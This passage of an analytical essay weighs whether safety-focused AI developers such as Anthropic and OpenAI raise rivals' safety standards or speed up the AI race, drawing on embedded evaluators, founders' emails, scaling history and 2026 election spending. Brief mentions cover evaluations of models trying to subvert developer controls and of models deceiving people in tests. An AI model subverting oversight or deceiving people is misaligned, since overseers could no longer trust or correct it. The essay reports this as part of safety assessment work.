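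Companies have weakened their policies in other ways too. In the same update, OpenAI took AI persuasion out of its framework and planned to handle that risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune described this as making mandatory testing voluntary.

A month later Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without fully defining ASL-4, although its first RSP had promised to define each level before reaching the one below it. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that the policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. The original promise also included tests to give early warning that a model was getting close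 to those thresholds.

So Anthropic, the company meant to raise its rivals' standards, has loosened its own policy more than once. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the RSP, five from 2026. Some revisions only clarified the text, but a rival that wanted to match Anthropic's standard would have had to keep checking for changes.

### Outside evaluators

The most recent test began on 12 September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to its systems, similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei pointed to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they regulate.

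Rivals endorsed the essay within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that it appeared at 10 a.m. in New York. Elon Musk endorsed it an hour later, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m. Altman also pledged that day that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". Musk wrote that Amodei was right, and Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct though the details needed work. Neither promised such access in the posts Berkowitz quoted.

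#### What Anthropic did

Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties. Anthropic then announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR had begun work.

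Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (CNA). They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of its three tiers need its approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

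METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The report disclosed this and quoted Anthropic's reason, which was to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason for anyone worried about a race. It also shows a limit of the race to the top, because the most useful evidence about risk can also help a rival go faster.

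#### What OpenAI did

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. The table compares OpenAI's other three agreements to the one METR has with Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Limits on publishing |
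|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see | Anthropic may require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question |
| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a wider study of its monitoring is not yet agreed | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
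| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, using a handful of models | OpenAI may redact non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

METR appears in the table twice, which makes the comparison fairly clean. The same nonprofit got broad access at Anthropic and one training run at OpenAI, though it may set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

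Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* said that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Its staff were to start six weeks of work in early December. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described a larger project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts them, they must tell the company before any substantial conversation, according to the NPR report in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

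Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, said that Altman had overpromised in September and that the company wanted to "quietly walk back" the promise. OpenAI replied that it expected the relationships to deepen and that the field had no standards for such work yet.

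In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the four organisations were good choices and welcomed the work. But he noticed that none of them would check whether OpenAI followed its own safety practices and commitments. He considered this an evaluator's main function, and Amodei had listed it first.

OpenAI had nonetheless moved a long way since the summer, when outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. A four-month project is much longer, though it falls well short of what Altman promised.

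#### Did OpenAI copy Anthropic?

Altman's pledge is a clear case of imitation, since he made it on the day of Amodei's essay and promised the same unusual kind of access. It is harder to credit Anthropic for what OpenAI delivered two months later.

By then every large developer had other reasons to give outsiders access. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that included independent outside assessment. California sued OpenAI in the week of its announcement, citing the Hugging Face attack. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concluded that political pressure had forced the company to act, whereas Mowshowitz wrote that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. OpenAI linked the assessments to the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The access it gave also fits the Accord's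 call for independent assessment better than Altman's promise of something close to an employee's view.

Outside assessment was already spreading before September. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In July, Illinois passed a law that will require independent audits from 2028 for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). OpenAI would probably have accepted some outside assessment even without Amodei's essay. The essay may have led OpenAI to accept it sooner, and it gave critics a promise to measure OpenAI against.

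### Two races at once

Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's approach even if rivals copy it faithfully. Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence so that it can also lead on safety, and he argues that its example draws other companies into both races. He considers the safety standard Anthropic is aiming for "woefully inadequate", so in his view a rival that matches it has still built something dangerous, and has built it sooner. In the break-even calculation, this would mean that copying lowers *a* by less than racing raises it.

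Amodei says that Anthropic does not need to be first, and that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. The benefit of being first is therefore extra influence, which has to outweigh the extra speed it adds to the field. Amodei doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

Amodei's answer starts from a different view of the danger. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, and that good choices can make it very small. If so, a standard that careful companies can reach today could be good enough, and spreading it would be worth some acceleration. He believes that Anthropic's record supports the strategy and that the company's existence lowers the total risk. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

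Mowshowitz replies that Amodei never explains why he thinks Anthropic can build the technology safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. This seems to be the real disagreement, and better evidence about copying would not settle it, because a company can be very influential and still spread a standard that is too low. SaferAI's grades give Mowshowitz some support, though they predate the RSP's new reporting duties and are based on the practices of much older industries.

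Amodei does not rely on example alone. His November essay proposes laws on risk assessment, audits, embedded evaluators and the pace of development, and he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Mowshowitz agrees with much of this but doubts that the rules would be effective. He thinks a company determined to game a required risk report could do so fairly easily.

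### How to tell imitation from a common cause

Safety frameworks will be less useful as evidence of copying from now on. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one, and the EU's code of practice asks for similar measures. OpenAI has written a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit these rules, and Anthropic has a separate document for California. A developer that publishes a new framework in 2027 may therefore be doing so only because of these rules.

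Practices that no government has asked for would be a better test of whether rivals copy a cautious developer. Anthropic has two. It waits 14 days before using a new model to help build others, and it is delaying its next pretraining run. If Google or OpenAI did either before a law or agreement required it, and had not had an accident that would explain the change, Anthropic's example would be the most likely reason. Anthropic has only just announced the delay, so it is too early to tell whether rivals will copy it.

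We could also check whether rivals loosen their policies after the leader does, using METR's December 2025 comparison as a baseline. If the other seven companies with conditions for halting development weakened those conditions soon after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, copying would be one explanation, though fiercer competition could have led all of them, including Anthropic, to loosen their policies. If the seven kept their conditions, they presumably had their own reasons for doing so.

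If recruits carry the message, as Amodei says, the companies that compete with Anthropic for staff should change sooner than companies that face the same regulators but hire different people. The early policies from OpenAI and Google DeepMind fit this prediction, but governments were also watching those two companies most closely, so government pressure could explain the policies too. Amodei could do more than anyone else to tell these explanations apart by naming the practices his recruits mentioned and saying which companies changed, and when.

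## Have companies founded for safety sped up the race?

Anthropic seems to have had some influence on how carefully its rivals work. Critics say Anthropic and OpenAI have had a much bigger influence on how fast everyone works, which would push *a* above 1 in the break-even calculation. The founders of both companies saw this danger early, and some of what they wrote about it is now public.

### "Someone other than Google"

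On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the email, along with others released by OpenAI and through Musk's lawsuit against it.

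In his email, Altman assumes that others would build AI anyway, but he gives no reason to think Google would be careless. Musk gave one when the lawsuit came to trial in 2026, testifying that Google's co-founder Larry Page had said it would be fine if AI wiped out humanity so long as AI survived, and had called him a "speciesist" for objecting. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports that Musk asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and settled on an open-source nonprofit. His testimony is weaker evidence than the emails because he was recalling an old private conversation while suing the company he had helped to found. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found he had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

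In the emails, the founders worried more about power than about carelessness. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind, the AI company Google had bought two years earlier, was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In 2017 OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, but that the company structure Musk wanted could make him a dictator instead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this fear of a rival winning would count as enmity, which makes every team less careful.

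Hassabis thought the danger came from OpenAI. In January 2016 he wrote to Musk that its plan to publish its work openly "may increase the risk to the world", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Sutskever told his colleagues that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

OpenAI's leaders understood the danger of racing but still believed they had to be in front. By July 2017 Sutskever thought OpenAI needed "the best AI results each year" and "an overwhelming hardware advantage" to build safe AGI, according to an email later published by OpenAI (2024). Six months later Brockman wrote that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI was unwilling to destroy the world in a close race.

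Seven OpenAI employees left to start Anthropic in early 2021. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Dario Amodei called their plan a bet on "scaling plus safety" and said they wanted an organisation wholly devoted to it. Scaling means making models larger and training them with more data and computing power.

Anthropic was more explicit about the frontier in March 2023, when its *Core Views on AI Safety* argued that some safety research needs large models, but that the company must "make every effort" to keep such research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. A month later TechCrunch reported on an Anthropic document for investors, in which the company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". A company could sincerely believe both, but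 the prediction gave investors a reason to hurry.

### What Anthropic told its early supporters

Some early supporters thought Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier at all. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in the company, believed this after talking to Amodei. The writer Gwern Branwen, who spoke to Amodei in October 2022, remembered a more specific promise, that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for somebody else to raise the standard first.

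The first two versions of Claude fitted this description. Then, in March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it beat GPT-4 on most of the usual tests. Some employees have since said that holding back was the company's strategy for a time but never an explicit commitment.

The release is documented, but the private assurances are known only from the people who heard them, and nobody has published a written promise. Branwen gave his account after Moskovitz's was public, so the two are not fully independent, but they still make it likely that Amodei said something close to what they remember. We can only infer whether he meant it as a promise or as a description of current plans, though a founder raising money from people worried about a race had good reason to make the difference clear.

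### Did the founders speed up language models?

Anthropic's founders did much of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 while at OpenAI. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei helped write a January 2020 paper on scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how a language model improves as it grows. Brown was first author on the GPT-3 paper.

According to the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), Amodei argued that OpenAI should enlarge its models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, so that it would have time to make them safe while it was ahead. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, while some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually.

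How much this sped up the field has to be inferred. The sizes of the largest conventional language models give a rough idea.

| Announced | Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 |
| August 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8.3 |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 |
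| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 |

From GPT-2 to Turing-NLG, the record parameter count for a language model grew about elevenfold in a year. At that pace, somebody would have built a model of GPT-3's size by early 2021, about eight months after OpenAI did. In practice, other developers took about a year to match it. Eight months may be too low because Nvidia's work built on GPT-2, so the pace before GPT-3 was already partly due to OpenAI. Parameter count is also a crude measure of what a model can do.

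Amodei's group was also only partly responsible for OpenAI's share in speeding up the race. Alec Radford, who did not join Anthropic, started the GPT series, and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman all supported making the models bigger. OpenAI would probably have gone ahead without the future founders of Anthropic, though perhaps more slowly.

Safety research also helped make chatbots saleable. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. Any company selling a chatbot would have wanted a similar method, so without their work one would probably have been developed anyway, but later.

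OpenAI directly helped its rivals by publishing its research. In July 2017 Sutskever reported to Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to teach simulated figures to run and jump. The following January Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, warned Musk that if OpenAI could not afford to compete with Google but kept publishing, it "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale. He preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla, whose revenue could pay for more computing power.

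### Did fear of Anthropic hasten ChatGPT?

In November 2023 Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in the Atlantic that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI in autumn 2022. Three people who were at the company said its leaders then told staff to launch a chatbot within weeks. Kevin Roose of the New York Times had already reported that some OpenAI executives were worried about rival chatbots in general.

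Anthropic kept the first Claude to itself in 2022, hoping to avoid a rush, but if the Atlantic's account is right, it helped to start one. A company can put pressure on competitors just by having a product they expect it to release. The direct effect was probably small, though. Rumours about Anthropic may have brought ChatGPT's release forward by a few months, but OpenAI was already preparing GPT-4 for early 2023 and could have released a chatbot with it.

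ChatGPT's success mattered far more than its exact release date. Hao reports that after GPT-3, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged colleagues to pool their computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders did not adopt the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them. Meta's leaders had also turned down researchers who wanted to build large language models. Hao concludes that even in Silicon Valley, other companies and investors put money into scaling without reservation only after they had seen ChatGPT.

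### Money and people

OpenAI's founding raised AI researchers' pay, at least for a while. In December 2015 Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers", and suggested raising salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk wanted to announce funding of $1 billion instead of $100 million, so that OpenAI would not sound "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook.

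Yet companies were bidding for AI researchers before OpenAI existed. In February 2016, Brockman noted that Facebook was paying one candidate $800,000 a year and had verbally offered another researcher about $1.25 million. Karpathy estimated DeepMind's operating expenses that year at around $250 million. OpenAI seems mainly to have moved scarce researchers between companies.

Anthropic's early money is a better example of capital that might not otherwise have gone into frontier models. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds work on AI risk, led the company's $124 million funding round in 2021. An investor like him is unlikely to have given the same money to Google. But Tallinn had also invested early in DeepMind. Amazon and Google later put billions into Anthropic that they might otherwise have spent on their own AI projects, so nobody can say how much of the total was new.

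### A new competitor each time

Critics conclude that every attempt to create a safer developer has added a competitor without restraining the race. DeepMind fits the pattern, since its co-founder Shane Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, a year after the company began. People who distrusted DeepMind's owner started OpenAI, and people who left OpenAI started Anthropic. Musk launched xAI in 2023, and Sutskever left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence in 2024. None of the older companies closed as a result.

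So the newcomers have made the field more crowded instead of replacing careless teams, which is the less favourable case in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. They have also brought some restraint, since Anthropic has held back models and its rivals have adopted some of its practices. Critics can fairly say that the newcomers have certainly added competition but only modest restraint.

Defenders first reply that scaling was coming anyway. Karpathy's 2018 email supports this, since he thought progress came mostly from computing power and data, and that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. In March 2022 Amodei listed large language models in several countries and remarked that "everyone has one nowadays". But most of those models appeared after GPT-3, so they are evidence that others could follow quickly, not that others would have gone first.

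The field already had plenty of money and hardware. In 2017, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI teams, had about 100,000 graphics chips, while OpenAI had 600. If money and hardware had been enough, Google would have built GPT-3 before OpenAI did. According to Hao, Google was unwilling to stake so much of its computing power on one kind of model.

Altman has offered a different defence, that some acceleration is good. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), he argued that starting earlier would make the later stages slower and easier to manage, because fewer unused chips would be available to run a sudden breakthrough. The argument depends on chip supply not growing faster in response. A year later the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production, which would reduce the benefit he had described.

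The strongest reply is that these companies produced much of the best-known safety research and some of the most widely heard warnings. Both companies helped develop ways of studying what happens inside models, and Anthropic's staff have published evidence of their own models deceiving people in tests. Some of this work needed access to frontier models, but not all of it needed a new company. Amodei and several colleagues published the influential *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, when he was at Google. People who think the research will make the decisive difference can reasonably accept a year or two of acceleration in exchange for it, while those who think it is far from adequate will see little return for the lost time.

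### Can talk of a race create one?

Companies may also speed each other up by describing their work as a race. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh made this argument, mostly about countries, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They thought talk of a race was dangerous even if no race was under way, because it could encourage people to cut corners on safety and could start an actual race. If one side believes the other is racing, it speeds up, which gives the other side a real reason to do the same. They suggested presenting AI as a shared project instead.

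Haydn Belfield gave two historical warnings in *Are You Really in a Race?* (2022), both about men who helped build up the weapons they feared while trying to prevent a catastrophe. The physicist Leo Szilard pressed the United States to work on an atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first, but Germany had given up any serious attempt by 1942. The analyst Daniel Ellsberg worked on American nuclear strategy in the late 1950s, believing that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but he learned in 1961 that it had four.

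OpenAI's emails contain a similar mistake. In February 2016 Musk put the chance of DeepMind creating human-level AI within two or three years at probably more than 10%, and added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That is sensible advice for a business but dangerous for someone who fears a race, because a company that overestimates its rivals will hurry when it doesn't need to, and its rivals will notice. In October 2020, months after OpenAI had published GPT-3, then the largest language model of its kind, Altman still wrote that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind" without many billions of dollars.

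The argument has limits. Google rushed to respond to ChatGPT because millions of people were using a product that might replace its search engine, and it would have done so however anyone described the competition. Coming first may also be valuable. At the 2026 trial, the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified that the first company to develop AGI "would have a very big advantage", ABC News reported. If he is right, companies will compete for that advantage even if they all stop calling it a race.

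Since 2018 the argument has mostly been about China. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese race to AGI, and that US companies were using the idea to oppose regulation. Rendall and colleagues reached a similar view of China's intentions this year. Talk of a race seems most harmful where people know least about their rivals, because they lack the information to correct exaggerated fears. American AI companies can at least learn about one another by testing each other's products and hiring each other's staff.

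### How fast would AI have advanced without them?

Nobody can rerun the past decade without OpenAI or Anthropic, so how much they sped up the race will stay uncertain. Some critics guess that OpenAI brought products like ChatGPT forward by several years. Defenders sometimes write as if the figure were close to zero. The best evidence is whether others were making the same discoveries at the same time, and whether they had begun before they saw OpenAI's results.

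Chatbots were close to a simultaneous discovery. Google described one called Meena in January 2020 and had LaMDA by 2021, so the technology would have existed without OpenAI. Another company was less likely to have released a chatbot to everyone when OpenAI did, since Google had chosen to wait.

Very large language models are a harder case. DeepMind finished training Gopher in late 2020, only months after the GPT-3 paper, so the work looks independent. But Hao reports that Geoffrey Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019 with a memo arguing for scaling language models, and that GPT-3 then led DeepMind to spend more on the idea. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model within about four months. Rivals can evidently catch up quickly once somebody has shown that an approach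 works, but it is unclear how long they would have taken to try it themselves.

If AI progress depends on a few people, their refusal to do the work could delay it by more than the speed of later copying suggests. Radford's early work on GPT, for example, attracted little attention, and a small group inside OpenAI chose to scale it up when many colleagues doubted that it would work.

On this evidence, OpenAI probably brought large language models forward by about a year and the commercial boom by somewhat more. Anthropic's effect as a separate company is harder to detect, because it released its first product when Google and Microsoft were already rushing to respond to ChatGPT. Its founders may have done more to speed up AI while they were at OpenAI.

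None of this shows how much time the world would gain if Anthropic stopped now. In 2019 few companies were willing to bet on scaling, so a refusal by the people who knew how to do it might have mattered a great deal. By 2026 their methods were public and several companies were spending tens of billions of dollars a year on them, so a founder who was hard to replace when the race began could be much easier to replace today.

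## Who now shapes the public story about AI safety?

Critics who blame Anthropic and OpenAI for speeding up AI can still accept that people may take the two companies' warnings more seriously because they build the technology. If such companies stayed quiet, politicians and less careful companies might decide what AI safety means.

If rivals had taken over the public story about AI safety, officials would use their terms, reporters would quote them, legislatures would pass the bills they wanted, and candidates they funded would win elections. In 2026, these signs were mixed.

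### What officials call it

Britain held the first international summit on the dangers of AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and named it the AI Safety Summit. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". Fifteen months later, France named its summit the AI Action Summit. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the audience there that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Neither the US nor Britain signed the closing statement. India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, with safe and trusted AI as one of seven themes.

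Within days of the Paris meeting, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Both bodies kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. The renaming probably hurt people who worry about bias more than people who worry about catastrophe, because much of the work on catastrophic risks continued under the new names.

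President Trump went further on 29 September 2026 and ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Under the order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* printed in full, the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms. A week earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Existing laws and contracts keep their wording, but Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

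Trump's order applies the term "Super Intelligence" to everything that federal law already counts as AI, including the chatbots that answer questions on a government website. Scientists use the term for something narrower and more alarming, a system that outdoes people at every kind of mental work (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, which sounds like a ban on all AI under the government's new definition.

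This is the clearest case of someone taking over the safety movement's language. Anthropic accepted the new term that day by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, though the Accord called for outside assessment, which safety groups had wanted for years.

The new name doesn't seem to have improved AI's reputation either. Five weeks later, two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Deciding what agencies write on their websites gives a president little control over the public story.

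### Laws that still name catastrophe

State legislators have been more receptive to the older concern about catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, also by Scott Wiener, after much of the industry opposed it. So the safety groups got their concern into law, but in a weaker form than they wanted.

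Congress has passed no general law on AI safety. Opponents of state AI laws tried to get Congress to ban them through a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the final push to remove it, argued that the ban would let big technology companies keep exploiting children, creative workers and conservatives. People whose worries were quite different from those of safety groups had helped to protect the kind of law those groups wanted. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

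### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns?

Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI rules in the 2026 elections. Each had one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats. The table combines figures from NDTV Profit and from Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

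| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light rules, and one national law that overrides the states' | Stricter safeguards |
| Well-known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

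Other totals are lower. The writer Molly White's tracker showed $79 million in spending by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. Its total is lower perhaps because it left out races for governor and some other costs.

Leading the Future's better record is less impressive than it looks, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. In late October, Sledge calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that the AI committees had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future lost one of the few races where it took a real risk. Two of its committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in heavily Republican South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

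The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Bores had helped write New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI, and Leading the Future wanted to make an example of anyone who wrote such laws. Public First spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future, but Bores still lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores thought the money had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

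Leading the Future's victory also hurt its fundraising. After OpenAI's employees protested about the Bores race, Brockman dropped a plan to give the network another $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor it had named, said in October that he would not give again. That month Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Some of the candidates Leading the Future helped now sound like its opponents. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and backed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and warned that AI "could also destroy our kids". Meanwhile, Public First helped elect Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law.

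A side that loses the public argument can still win in Congress, because a determined minority can block a bill in the Senate. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman reminded the group's opponents that AI regulation cannot pass there without 60 votes.

Much of the money on both sides came from the technology industry. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, spent over $1 million against two congressional candidates, both of whom lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Judging by campaign money, the industry has not silenced the case for regulation, and part of the industry is now paying to make it. Anthropic's defenders would hope for this from a safety-focused developer,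 but it also gives critics an obvious reason to doubt the case.

### Safetywashing and rules that suit incumbents

Companies' talk about safety has changed with the political climate. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate to create an agency that would license powerful AI models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In September 2026 he agreed that the industry should slow down, although OpenAI's president had by then given $25 million to a campaign against strict rules.

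In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues put the charge in technical terms by comparing models' scores on tests meant to measure safety with their scores on tests of general ability. The two often rose together, so a company can report progress on safety when it has only built a stronger model.

Felix de Simone of the campaign group PauseAI US compares AI companies with Exxon and thinks campaigners should not allow industry "to set the narrative", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. He objects to people in the safety community who still sort the companies into good and bad. Anthropic can reply that it has made sacrifices to back up some of its statements, by withholding Mythos and postponing a training run. Those acts are better evidence than any statement, though outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for part of what it gave up.

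The other charge is that leading companies want rules that protect them from competition. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. A year later, The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that audits and tests cost a rich company little but can ruin a new one, and that they could be even harder on the open models that compete with Anthropic on price. The magazine also alleged that the evaluators Amodei favours are too close to him. It reported that Open Philanthropy, which Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky co-founded, had partly funded METR, and that Karnofsky is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president.

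Amodei answered Sacks by pointing out that SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. He added that Anthropic sells to thousands of start-ups and has no interest in harming them. His reply answers the complaint about small companies fairly well, but it is weaker on well-funded newcomers and on open-model developers whose revenue grows past the threshold.

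A rule can suit Anthropic and still make AI safer, so the company's motive doesn't settle whether the rule is good. A more useful test is whether the rule could hurt the company that proposes it. Karpf discusses who should have the power to impose such rules in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that bank supervisors are effective because the government can punish a bank that defies them, and that Amodei's evaluators had no such backing. Amodei's November proposals come closer to passing the test, since they would let the government block a release or a training run at any frontier company, including Anthropic.

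### Electricity bills, children and jobs

Many of the people who made AI an election issue belonged to neither camp. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Other counts differ by a few. Many of these measures are milder than a ban. Some apply only to sites above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, and some last only 180 days.

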